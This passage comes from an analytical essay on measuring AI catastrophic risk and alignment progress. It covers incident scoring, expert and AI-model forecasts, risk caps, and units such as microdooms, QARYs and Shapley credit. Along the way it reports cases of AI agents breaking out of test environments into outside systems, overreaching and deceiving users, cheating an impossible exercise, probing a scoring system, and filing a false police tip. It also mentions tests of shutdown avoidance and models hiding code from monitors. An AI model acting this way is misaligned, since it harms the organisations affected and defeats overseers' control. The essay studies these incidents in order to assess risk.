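Asking each of the 1,000 test questions once would probably not reveal the behaviour, but asking 100,000 such questions almost certainly would.

Jones and colleagues used 900 requests for dangerous chemical and biological information to forecast the risk for 90,000. Their forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 percent of the time. A factor of ten is a large error by engineering standards, but a simpler statistical method did much worse and more often underestimated the risk. The researchers also forecast how often models would choose to seek power or avoid shutdown, but only in multiple-choice questions, and the answers may be a poor guide to what an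 agent would do.

The method could improve on a plain misbehaviour rate because it accounts for the amount of use. A company could report how many questions its model can answer before a given failure becomes likely, and check whether that number is growing faster than the model's use. But the forecasts so far cover at most a thousandfold increase in the number of questions, far less than the increase from a test to billions of questions. They assume that the questions in use resemble those in the test, but people who want to misuse a model change their questions until something works. Researchers also have to know which behaviour to look for.

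### Scoring the incidents of 2026 as precursors

Real incidents provide data as well as tests. The attack on Hugging Face was the largest of several in the summer of 2026. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts that by mid-August, agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside companies from environments that were supposed to be secure. AISI disclosed that models had affected "real people and organizations" during its tests (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*). In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies.

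Several of these count as precursors, since they defeated some safeguards and stopped well short of catastrophe. To score the July attack as nuclear regulators score near misses, analysts would need to know how likely the agents were to go on to seek lasting control of computers, escape notice long enough to get it, and keep operating after people tried to stop them. Nobody has the data to tell whether each step had a 1 percent chance, which would make the score one in a million, or a 30 percent chance, which would make it 2.7 percent, or 27,000 times as high.

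The agents' motives make the attack even harder to score. METR found that the agents mainly seemed to want to understand how an automated system was scoring their work. One analyst might count the absence of any wish for power as a safeguard that held, and give the attack a low score. Another might reply that a diesel generator either starts or doesn't, whereas an agent's goals can change with the next round of training, so nobody should rely on them as a safeguard. The second view seems wiser for a score meant for future models, though the first may fairly describe the danger in July.

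METR already grades incidents in a simpler way. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and scores each for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception. Twenty-five of the cases involve both. The scores are useful for comparing agents' conduct across incidents, but they don't measure how close an incident came to catastrophe, because an agent can overreach a great deal in a place where it can do no lasting harm.

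The number of incidents doesn't give a reliable trend either. Constantin (2026) reports in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* that AISI and OpenAI disclosed further cases on the same day in early August. Disclosures may cluster because one incident prompts organisations to search old records. Without the number of agent runs in each period, a rise in incidents could reflect worse behaviour, more use or a more thorough search. Investigations can also be incomplete. METR's covered mostly one week in July, and the later break-in at OpenAI's own systems was outside its scope.

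Researchers can rerun an AI incident safely, which engineers can't do with a nuclear accident like Three Mile Island. They can put the same model back into an isolated copy of the same situation and see how often it goes further than it did the first time. This approach would suit a case AISI describes, in which a faulty exercise was impossible to solve and one model tried so persistently to cheat that it set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less well-designed systems. Repeating the exercise with weaker defences would show how much protection each one provided. Such work can be expensive. METR estimates that its investigation used about $400,000 worth of computing credits.

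Analysts could also compare risks without knowing their absolute size. In July, one of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam, and it did little direct harm. But it took two months for anyone to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called unacceptable, according to *Fortune* (October 2026). If poor monitoring adds the same unknown risk each week, finding the fault in one week instead of nearly nine would cut the risk score by almost 90 percent. Companies could track this delay now, from one incident to the next.

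## Expert probabilities as a measure of progress

When nobody can count catastrophes or say how close an incident came to one, any estimate of the total risk has to come from someone's judgment. Regulators might still be able to use such estimates, but it is harder to tell from them whether safety research is working, because a forecast can fall for reasons unrelated to research.

### A cap based on assessors' estimates

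The AI Futures Project proposed its risk cap in August 2026, a week after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to support work on ways to pace AI development. The cap is the last of four options, and the group thinks it would be the best if done well. The other three regulate things that auditors can check more easily, such as how much compute a company uses for capability research, but these are imperfect measures of danger.

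Under the cap, several outside assessors would have the same access to each company as its employees. Each would estimate the risk from the company's operations over a set future period, and the government would take a weighted average of the estimates, using the same weights for every company. A company could stay under the cap by slowing down, withdrawing a misaligned model, or choosing a safer but less efficient design.

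The figure of 1 percent a month comes from an example. The group supposes that AI would take 18 months at full speed to get from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at virtually everything. It also supposes that three companies are at the frontier and that the cap would bring the total risk of an AI takeover down from 75 percent to about 40 percent. Gan fitted the yield of safety research to the same two percentages, and as in that calculation, 40 percent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.511. Three companies operating for 18 months make 54 company-months, and

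0.511 ÷ 54 = 0.0095

or roughly 1 percent per company per month.

This calculation uses the length of the full-speed scenario, although the cap would probably slow development. If the same progress took the three companies 30 months, or 90 company-months, the cap would have to be 0.57 percent a month to keep the total risk at 40 percent. At 1 percent a month, the total would be 59 percent. The group also expects the early months to be less dangerous than the late ones, so it would set the cap above the average monthly risk. If the cap were 2 percent and the companies reached it every month for 18 months, the total would be 66 percent.

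Nobody involved considers 1 percent a month safe. The 40 percent is the group's estimate of what the United States could achieve alone while staying ahead of China, and the group calls the resulting threshold "enormously high" compared with the one for aircraft.

The group raises several objections to its own plan. The assessors might be inaccurate, and companies would press them to find less risk. A government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked. Nobody could prove that an assessor's judgment was biased, whereas it is easier to catch someone breaking a limit on compute. The estimates might also miss side effects, such as how much a rival could steal or copy from a more capable model.

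The most important objection for tracking progress is that a monthly cap rewards companies for keeping near-term risk low but may do little for long-run alignment research. A method that will protect models two years from now has no effect on next month's estimate, so a regulator watching it wouldn't see the method's benefit until much later.

Experts had similar doubts before the proposal appeared. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 166 experts who answered in September and October 2024. The experts generally agreed that reliable methods for estimating AI risk were lacking and that companies might understate risks, intentionally or not, to stay under a threshold. Outside assessors help with understated risks but not with the lack of reliable methods.

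### Automated forecasters inside the labs

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), the economist Jason Abaluck proposes giving much of the assessors' work to AI. A public agency or its contractor would run several forecasting models with read-only access to every leading lab's code, training runs and research notes. Each model would independently forecast the chance of specific disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months, assuming the lab carried on as planned. If the chance became too high, the lab would have to pause until the forecast risk of resuming had stayed low for a fixed period.

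Abaluck wants each question to be as precise as a betting contract. In one example, forecasters assume that OpenAI releases a future model before June 2028 without certain biosecurity safeguards. They then estimate the probability that, by June 2029, an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people and access to the model contributed substantially. That outcome is far easier to judge afterwards than an "irreversible takeover".

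The models would also forecast things that happen often, such as release dates, benchmark scores and minor security incidents. Regulators could then check whether the forecasts were accurate and whether inside access improved them. Labs might hide information to avoid a pause, and Abaluck recommends penalties for doing so, up to criminal prosecution. The labs' own models might also hide code, which Abaluck thinks nobody can entirely prevent. This would be a serious weakness, because the risk forecast would be too low exactly when a model was actively deceiving people.

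Abaluck does not set a threshold but says that a 10 percent chance of extinction within a year would require immediate action. That is about 0.9 percent a month. A single company at the AI Futures Project's limit would run a slightly higher monthly risk, but of a takeover, which people might survive. Where to set the limit depends partly on how much risk people will accept. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of the national security experts it surveyed thought the risk of an AI catastrophe had already reached or exceeded what they would accept to lead the world in AI.

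When Abaluck wrote in June, the best human forecasters were still more accurate than AI models. By August, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled humans on ForecastBench, a standard test of forecasting.

In September, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced AIRO, a public dashboard like Abaluck's, except that its models search the web instead of a lab's files. Four leading models forecast the chance that AI will be the immediate cause of a catastrophe that kills at least 10 percent of humanity. The first two columns below give the median forecasts from September 10. The last column gives the average hazard those forecasts imply for the time since the previous row.

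| Period | Chance of catastrophe by its end | Implied hazard per year |
|---|---|---|
| Next 12 months | 0.01 percent | 0.01 percent |
| To the end of 2030 | 0.47 percent | 0.14 percent |
| To the end of 2050 | 6 percent | 0.29 percent |
| To the end of 2100 | 12.3 percent | 0.14 percent |

These rates are rough because the median at each date may come from different models, but they show the hazard rising almost thirtyfold and later halving. They are also so low that a cap of 1 percent a month would not restrain anyone for decades if the assessors' estimates were similar to those of these models. The choice of assessors could therefore matter more than the level of the cap.

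### How far apart the estimates are

The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research organisation that ran them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. The 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers led to headlines about a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts.

Smaller groups have disagreed much more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project with 22 people. The worried participants, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting world events), put it at 0.12 percent, about 170 times lower.

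The institute also runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives answers collected between May 19 and June 10, 2026. The panel considered a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10 percent of people within five years. These are the experts' median estimates:

| By | If AI progress is slow to 2030 | No assumption about progress | If AI progress is rapid to 2030 |
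|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08 percent | 0.3 percent | 1 percent |
| 2050 | 1 percent | 2 percent | 5 percent |
| 2100 | 2 percent | 5 percent | 10 percent |

Probability estimates can depend as much on how the question defines the event as on who answers it. The same experts gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage, about thirty times their estimate for the larger catastrophe by the same date.

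Published estimates may use the word "catastrophe" for either kind of event. Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. On current trajectories, the experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Losses of more than $100 billion were enough to count as catastrophic, according to *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a post about the study. These estimates are therefore not directly comparable with the panel's much lower figure of 0.3 percent by 2030.

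Even allowing for this, the two sets of answers are hard to reconcile. If each of 18 kinds of catastrophe had an independent 10 percent chance of happening within five years, the chance of at least one would be 85 percent. The panel's answers about its smaller harm event imply only about 16 percent by 2031. The experts in the larger survey may have expected many of these disasters to coincide, or the two groups may disagree.

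To measure change, researchers need to ask the same people the same question again, and they have hardly begun to do so. In the panel's previous survey, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* repeated an earlier question for the first time. That question was about AI's overall effect on society by 2040. The AI dashboard will build a record faster because it runs weekly, but it uses whichever eligible models are most capable at the time. At launch, their forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5 percent (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5 percent (GPT-6 Astra). If a new model that agreed with GPT-6 Astra replaced Opus 5, the median would rise from 6 percent to about 7 even if the danger had not changed.

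### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

Forecasters have a checkable record on AI capabilities and their economic effects, but not on catastrophe. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

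Some of the forecasting errors were large. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most of the panel, predicted a score of 32 percent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. Models scored 40 percent a year before that date and 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026.

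Forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or GDP. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very fast development, was one of the most accurate predictions, with events moving 70 to 90 percent as quickly as it described.

The group's 75 percent for a takeover probably deserves somewhat more attention than the superforecasters' much lower numbers, since the sceptics' estimates rest partly on slow progress. But nothing in this record tests how well either side predicts what a capable system will do, which is a different skill from predicting how soon it will arrive. Earlier evidence doesn't favour either side. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters in a 2022 tournament on existential risks were about equally accurate on 38 questions that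 had resolved by mid-2025.

The errors in capability forecasts also make risk forecasts harder to interpret. As the panel's experts learn that progress is rapid, their risk estimate for 2100 should move from 5 percent towards 10. Safety research would have to halve the risk to keep the estimate at 5 percent, and anyone looking only at the estimate would conclude that the research had achieved nothing.

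### Learning that the danger was smaller

Good news about alignment has the opposite effect. Suppose a forecaster thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy, with a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, or hard, with a 35 percent risk. The forecast is the average, 20 percent. If the forecaster then learns that alignment is easy, the forecast drops to 5 percent, even though the risk was 5 percent all along.

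Now suppose that in some cases safety research also halves the hazard:

| What happens during the year | New forecast | Risk removed by the research |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster learns alignment is easy, no research | 5 percent | None |
| Forecaster learns alignment is hard, no research | 35 percent | None |
| Research halves the hazard, forecaster learns nothing about difficulty | 11 percent | 9 points |
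| Research halves the hazard, forecaster learns alignment is easy | 2.5 percent | 2.5 points |
| Research halves the hazard, forecaster learns alignment is hard | 19 percent | 16 points |

The research removes the most risk in the last case, yet the forecast there barely moves from 20 percent. In the first case, the forecast falls by 15 points even though there was no research.

Learning how hard alignment is can reduce risk if people act on what they learn. If developers would delay after a study found that alignment was hard, and the delay would cut the risk in that case from 35 percent to 15, then doing the study lowers the average risk from 20 percent to 10. All of that reduction comes from the hard case. Yet the forecast would fall furthest, to 5 percent, if the study found that alignment was easy and developers changed nothing.

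A forecaster with coherent beliefs also can't expect their own estimate to fall. Anyone who expected to say 15 percent next year, on average, would already have reason to say 15 percent today. In the example, the forecaster thinks moves to 5 and 35 percent are equally likely, and these average to the original 20. A fall in the estimate shows that things went better than the forecaster expected, but not necessarily that they improved.

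The average has to include the worlds where the catastrophe happens. In the earlier example, two quiet years lowered a forecast from 39 to 26 percent, but there was also an 18 percent chance of a catastrophe in those years, which would have raised the forecast to 100 percent. The weighted average of the two outcomes is still 39 percent. People who are around to read the forecasts will therefore tend to see them fall gradually.

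This rule applies to repeated forecasts of one event. Each monthly estimate in the AI Futures Project's plan concerns a different month, so an assessor could coherently expect the estimates to rise all year.

If forecasters keep revising in the same direction, as they have on AI capability, they may be failing to use what they know. They may also have been surprised only once. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. Its continuation could explain several misses.

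A forecaster can separate learning from progress by re-estimating last year's risk with this year's knowledge, much as NASA's analysts did for the Space Shuttle. In the last row of the table, the forecaster would raise last year's estimate from 20 to 35 percent and compare it with this year's 19 percent. This gives the correct reduction of 16 points, but only if the forecaster also knows how much of the change came from research.

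### Asking for two forecasts at once

A more direct method is to ask for two forecasts on the same day, one assuming a safety measure goes ahead and the other assuming it doesn't. Both rest on the same beliefs about how hard alignment is, so later news about difficulty can't be mistaken for an effect of the measure. *AI risk and policy forecasts* describes a 2023 exercise in which the forecasting site Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute brought forecasters and subject experts together to find the policies that would most reduce existential risk from misaligned AI.

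AIRO already includes conditional forecasts, mostly about capability. The models' forecast probabilities of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a median factor of 1.42 when they were conditional on the best score on a general index of AI capability reaching, in six months, the 75th percentile of each model's own predictions. Holding scores down wouldn't necessarily reduce risk by a similar factor, because high scores might also be a sign that companies were racing and cutting corners, and a rule that lowered the scores might not stop the corner-cutting.

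Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, uses an election to illustrate the problem. A forecaster might expect a worse economy if the opposition wins, only because voters turn to the opposition when the economy is already bad. Safety measures are especially prone to this confounding, since governments are likely to adopt them when frightened.

Suppose again that alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that a measure would halve the hazard in either case. If alignment is hard, alarming incidents make governments adopt the measure 80 percent of the time, but if it is easy they do so only 20 percent of the time. Among the worlds that adopt the measure, four in five are hard ones, so the forecast with the measure is

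0.8 × 19.4 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 16 percent

Among the worlds that don't, only one in five is hard, and the forecast is

0.2 × 35 + 0.8 × 5 = 11 percent

Both forecasts are correct, but together they make a very useful measure look harmful. They can also make a measure look more useful than it is. If careful governments adopt it along with several others, the benefits of all of them will appear to come from that one measure.

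Forecasters can fix the problem in the example by splitting the question further. The measure cuts the risk from 35 to 19 percent if alignment is hard, and from 5 to 2.5 percent if it is easy. Ten such yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human panel but not for AI forecasters. Alexander reports that at least one company tries something like this, though no study has shown how well it works. Splitting the question also can't correct for a cause that nobody thought to include.

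AI forecasters may be worse at conditional questions like these than at ordinary ones. They did significantly worse on them when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before Alexander wrote. In November 2026, experts at the institute thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and they were preparing a better test. They are also using Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. This should show whether AI forecasters can tell causes from coincidences at all, though AI development doesn't have fixed rules as a game does.

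Abaluck accepts that regulators would ideally know how much each possible rule would change the risk. That effect would depend heavily on the rule's details, so Abaluck settles for forecasts that assume the lab carries on as planned. These forecasts can show that someone needs to act, but not what to do.

Even a well-designed pair of forecasts is very hard to check. The government either adopts the measure or doesn't, so at least one of the two questions never resolves. The other resolves only once, and a decade without a catastrophe is consistent with a forecast of either 5 or 35 percent. Prediction markets are harder still to use because traders who correctly bet on extinction can't collect their winnings.

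Forecasters can get some evidence from milder events that happen often. A regulator could ask how likely an agent is to escape from a lab's test environment in the next six months, with and without a new containment method, and then introduce the method at half the labs, chosen at random. Randomizing would remove the confounding, and the answers would arrive within the year. The results could show which forecasters understand containment, but it is an open question whether the same people are also right about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a plan to use questions that resolve by 2030 to test whether the most accurate forecasters hold systematically different views on long-term existential risk.

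Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens would teach us little about which group was right. The worried group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. Suppose someone in 2023 had thought the two groups equally likely to be right. If the world then reached 2100 without a catastrophe, that person should raise the chance that the sceptics were right from 50 percent to only 56 percent.

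## Attempts to score alignment research by the risk it removes

Funders have to choose between safety projects now, even though experts' estimates of the total risk can differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Some people have tried to score a project or a career by how much risk it removes. Others count the research it produces, or estimate how much of the problem is left.

### Microdooms

A microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe, so lowering the risk from 20 to 19 percent averts 10,000 microdooms. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, averting one microdoom saves 8,000 lives on average. The unit doesn't count future generations, so people can use it to compare projects even if they disagree about how many people might live in the future.

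The simplest model in this unit assumes diminishing returns. It supposes that 350 people work on AI safety, that the ideal number is 100,000, and that a field of the ideal size would remove 20 percentage points of risk. The benefit grows with the logarithm of the workforce. If n is the current size, N the ideal size and M the risk that the ideal field would remove, this formula reproduces the model's result:

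risk removed = M × ln(n + 1) ÷ ln(N + 1)

One more career then removes 49 microdooms. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Change | Microdooms per added career |
|---|---|
| None | 49 |
| Ideal size of 1,000,000 instead of 100,000 | 41 |
| Current size of 1,100 instead of 350 | 16 |
| Removable risk of 2 points instead of 20 | 5 |

The result is proportional to the removable risk, which is as much a guess as the ideal size of the field. The ideal size hardly affects the result, though it sounds like the wildest guess. The formula also implies that the first person to work on AI safety removed 1.2 points of risk, and that the first 350 people removed about 10 points, half of what the ideal field could remove.

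A second version of the model assumes that the 350 people remove 10 points between them and that a tenth of them account for 90 percent of the benefit, a lopsided pattern called a Pareto distribution. The average is then 286 microdooms per person, but the median person removes 31. Someone at the 90th percentile removes 269, which is still below average.

The 286 is an average per person, so it doesn't conflict with the 49, which is what the next person adds in the first version. The existing 350 people in that version also average about 290 microdooms each. Crediting a new recruit with the field's average therefore overstates the recruit's effect about sixfold, even if every input is right.

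Microdooms measure total risk, so they also hide disagreements about timing. Suppose two people put total risk at 20 percent and agree that a project will halve the hazard for one year. Someone who expects the danger to last only that year would estimate that the project averts about 94,000 microdooms, while someone who expects it to be spread evenly over ten years would estimate about 9,000.

### What a doubling is worth

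People find it hard to guess directly how much risk one researcher removes. *How much does work in AI safety help the world* presents a tool that breaks the guess into three parts: the total risk from AI, the share of it that doubling the safety field would avert, and the size of the field when risky systems arrive. One reader replied that this only moved the confusion to the first two parts. The tool's makers agreed that these were hard to estimate, but found it much easier to say what range was reasonable.

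Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, used a similar method for students choosing a career. The calculation assumes that each doubling of all safety research cuts the risk by 5 percent. A new graduate has 3.6 years before human-level AI arrives and does the equivalent of 1.7 years of average research in that time, out of a field total of roughly 15,000. Hazem guesses that 30 percent of this work is work that nobody else would have done. The 1.7 years amount to 0.00016 of a doubling, so with a 0.75 percent risk of catastrophe, the career removes

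0.00016 × 0.05 × 0.0075 × 0.30 = 0.018 in a million

or about a fiftieth of a microdoom. Even on such sceptical inputs, Hazem concluded that the career does as much good as giving $5.1 million a year to the charities recommended by GiveWell, an evaluator that looks for the cheapest ways to save lives. Much of that value comes from counting some 90 billion present and future people.

The 0.75 percent figure was a mistake. Hazem had attributed it to the forecasting group Samotsvety, but a member of the group pointed out that its published estimate was 25 percent. That correction alone multiplies the result by 33, to 0.6 microdooms.

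At a 25 percent risk, a doubling removes 1.25 percentage points, almost the same as in the microdoom model. But a new career removes about 80 times as much risk in the microdoom model as in Hazem's. The microdoom model treats a new career as one person among 350, while Hazem counts it as 1.7 years of work among 15,000, which accounts for a factor of about 25. The remaining factor of three comes from the allowance for work that others would have done. Two people could therefore agree on the danger and the value of research but differ widely on how much one researcher contributes.

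*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* (2026) shows how widely one person's estimates can vary. The low estimate assumes that 10,000 researchers have a 1 percent chance of lowering the risk by one percentage point, which is 0.01 microdooms each. The middle estimate assumes that 2,500 researchers have a 50 percent chance of lowering it by five percentage points, which is 10 microdooms each, or a thousand times as much. Converted into years of life, the low estimate is 830 years per researcher and the middle one is 5 million, about six thousand times as much.

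### Quality-adjusted research years

The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, has commissioned models that score programmes without estimating risk. Their unit is the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is a year of full-time work done now by a machine learning research scientist of average ability, working at peak productivity on a topic as relevant as adversarial robustness (making models hard to fool). A year of other work counts as more or less than one QARY, depending on how it differs from this standard.

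Suppose the model counts a student's time at half a scientist's, the student's topic is twice as relevant as the standard one, the work will happen in three years, and there is an 80 percent chance that the student will still be in the field. The Center treats research as 20 percent less valuable for each year of delay, so a year of this student's work is worth

0.5 × 2 × 0.8³ × 0.8 = 0.41 QARYs

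A programme's score is the number of QARYs expected with it minus the number expected without it, divided by its cost. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) covers a prize for detecting hidden faults in models, and a workshop and a social event at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. A companion analysis covers programmes for students. Some of the results are:

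| Programme | Cost | QARYs gained | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, a fellowship for young students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Prize | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Conference workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Conference social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

The social event works out at $35 per year of research, which is hard to believe. Because the cost is so low, a small error in the event's estimated effect on each guest's later work would greatly change the score. The Center says in its evaluation that its models should support decisions, not determine them.

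The Center applies a yearly discount to later research because early work can shape a young field. It values one research year today as much as six research years eight years from now. Someone who thinks research becomes 20 percent more valuable each year, because researchers will have better models to study, would value a research year today at less than a quarter of one eight years from now. Changing the discount within this range changes the scores and can reverse the ranking of student and professional programmes.

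Evaluators can check some of the inputs to QARYs, such as how many participants go on to do research. QARYs require no assumption about the total risk, so they can't show whether a programme made anyone safer. They also don't count the work of politicians or lobbyists, although a law might remove more risk than a thousand research years. The Center suggests that evaluators could set an exchange rate between QARYs and risk, but that would bring back the unknown safety yield.

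### Log-odds of survival

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk, proposed a different unit in 2022. Yudkowsky thought humanity's chance of surviving was so close to zero that even doubling it would barely register as a gain. In a deliberately bleak essay, he suggested measuring a project by what it adds to the logarithm of the odds of survival. If p is the probability of survival, the score is

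log₂[p ÷ (1 − p)]

and a project that doubles the odds earns one point, or bit. At a 1 percent chance of survival the odds are 1 to 99. Doubling them to 2 to 99 gives a chance of about 2 percent. The same bit is worth far more when the odds are even:

| Chance of survival | After doubling the odds | Microdooms averted | After halving the cumulative hazard instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 2 percent | 9,800 | 10 percent |
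| 50 percent | 67 percent | 167,000 | 71 percent |
| 90 percent | 95 percent | 47,000 | 95 percent |

The last column uses the logarithmic unit of Gan's models. The two units nearly agree when catastrophe is unlikely. When it is very likely, halving the hazard is a much bigger achievement than doubling the odds of avoiding it, so a pessimist who confused the two units would badly misjudge a project.

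Log-odds make progress towards a distant goal easier to see. Raising a probability from 1 percent to 50 percent takes 6.6 bits, and each bit counts equally. We don't have to assume how much risk research could remove in total, but to convert bits into lives we must know where on the scale we are.

However, scoring projects in log-odds can lead funders to choose the wrong one. Suppose a funder thinks humanity's chance of survival is equally likely to be 1 percent or 50 percent. One project would add one bit, doubling the odds of survival, only in the first case, and another would do so only in the second. They have the same expected score, but the first raises the overall chance of survival by about half a percentage point and the second by more than eight. A funder who wants people to survive should choose the second.

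### Distance to a solution

Forecasters often ask when human-level AI will arrive, but rarely when alignment will be solved. In the summer of 2022, fourteen people met in London to discuss AI safety, and few of them had ever considered the second question. The few who gave a date said about 2037.

A calculation based on that date treats it as uncertain, with a standard deviation of ten years, and compares it with a public forecast for the arrival of human-level AI. It gives a 59 percent chance that the solution comes first. To turn the date into a risk, it takes the average P(doom) of 24 researchers, 29 percent, and assumes that a solution has a 90 percent chance of leading to a good outcome:

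risk = 0.29 × (1 − 0.9 × probability that alignment is solved by then)

The risk is 25 percent if human-level AI arrives in 2027, 16 percent if it arrives in 2037, and 7 percent if it arrives in 2047. This decline comes entirely from the assumed arrival date, so it would be the same even if all safety research stopped.

The calculation probably also counts safety work twice. Many of the 24 researchers had presumably already allowed for future safety research in their estimates, and the formula subtracts its benefits again. Two of them complained that their figures applied to much narrower questions. One, listed at 30 percent for AI trained through debate, said the figure came from a specific version of the method and that a fairer number might be about 10 percent.

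It is also unclear what would count as a solution. The calculation came with a proposed test, which was to ask fifteen experts whether a method would make advanced AI improve human lives, and to accept the method if their average confidence passed a threshold such as 95 percent. This would at least give the forecast a criterion for resolution, but it would record when experts became convinced, and they could be wrong.

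The 2026 essay with the guess that alignment is 10 to 20 percent done compares the field with two finished projects by effort instead of date. By its rough estimates, steam-engine safety took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, and rocketry up to the end of the Apollo programme took about 3.5 million. After 10,000 person-years, engineers had nearly finished making steam engines safe, while rocketry was still two decades from reaching the Moon. The essay places alignment somewhere between the two.

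If 3,600 to 27,000 person-years are 10 to 20 percent of the job, the whole job takes between 18,000 and 270,000 person-years. The essay forecasts that the field will grow by 20 percent a year. If 10 percent of the job is done now, that growth would bring the total to about 25 percent in five years. Growth of 50 percent a year would bring it to about 40 percent.

These projections assume that each person-year completes an equal share of the job, although the essay warns that the last stretch usually takes longer than expected. They also reveal little about risk, which might not fall at all until the job is nearly finished. The percentage is useful mainly for planning, since even a rough estimate suggests that the field is growing too slowly to meet a deadline five years away.

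### Sharing the credit

Even if we knew how much risk the whole field had removed, dividing the credit among projects would be difficult. Suppose a method for detecting deception and a method for correcting it remove 20 points of risk together, but neither removes any alone. If either project were missing, all 20 points would be lost, so each team can truthfully claim 20. A funder who added up the claims would count 40 points of risk reduction instead of 20.

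The Shapley value, from the mathematics of cooperation, avoids this by averaging over the order in which the projects arrive. If detection comes first, it adds nothing and correction adds 20. In the other order, detection adds 20. Each project's average is therefore 10. The method also works when counterfactual claims add up to too little:

| Two projects | Risk removed together | Counterfactual claim of each | Shapley share of each |
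|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 20 points | 20 | 10 |
| Either one is enough | 20 points | 0 | 10 |
| Each halves a risk of 20 percent | 15 points | 5 | 7.5 |

In the second row, two teams have found the same method independently. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who both invented calculus. If either had never lived, the other would still have invented it, so neither made a counterfactual difference, although the invention mattered enormously. The problem in the third row comes only from counting in percentage points. If we count halvings of the risk instead, each project contributes one.

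Sempere argues that donors who each maximise their own counterfactual impact can do less good together than they otherwise could. In one example, restated here in microdooms, two donors can either jointly fund a project that averts 15 or separately fund two projects that avert 10 each. Each donor can claim all 15 for the joint project, so both prefer it, even though the separate projects avert 20 in total. Each donor's Shapley share of the joint project is only 7.5, so donors who compare Shapley values would choose the separate projects.

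That changes if one donor has already paid for half of the joint project. The other donor would then add 15 by finishing it and only 10 otherwise, so should finish it. Critics of Shapley values raised this case, and defenders replied that a correct calculation would treat the payment as fixed. The reply seems right, but evaluators must then decide which other projects can still change.

Shapley values also require deciding what counts as one project. In the example with detection and correction, each gets 10 points. If nine separate teams were all essential to the correction method, each of the ten contributors would get 2 points, and the detection team's share would fall by four fifths without any change in its work. Shapley values are a fair way to divide a known total, but for alignment nobody knows the total, let alone what each combination of projects would have achieved, and twenty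 projects have more than a million combinations.

### Work that speeds up AI, or would have happened anyway

None of the scores so far account for harm that safety research might do. Michael Dickens, replying to Hazem, called this the biggest gap in the calculation. Dickens believes much past safety research made AI easier to sell and so brought dangerous systems closer. Yudkowsky replied that nearly all the difficulty is in making the research's effect positive, since even worthless research can distract people from better work.

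A project could lose a sizeable benefit by making the dangerous period start slightly earlier. At Gan's fitted yield, the field's ordinary work cuts later hazard by 8.3 percent a month. A project that cuts later hazard by 1 percent but makes the dangerous period start four days earlier does slightly more harm than good, because the field loses four days of research. If the field's yield were a quarter as large, the project could bring the period forward by two weeks before it became harmful.

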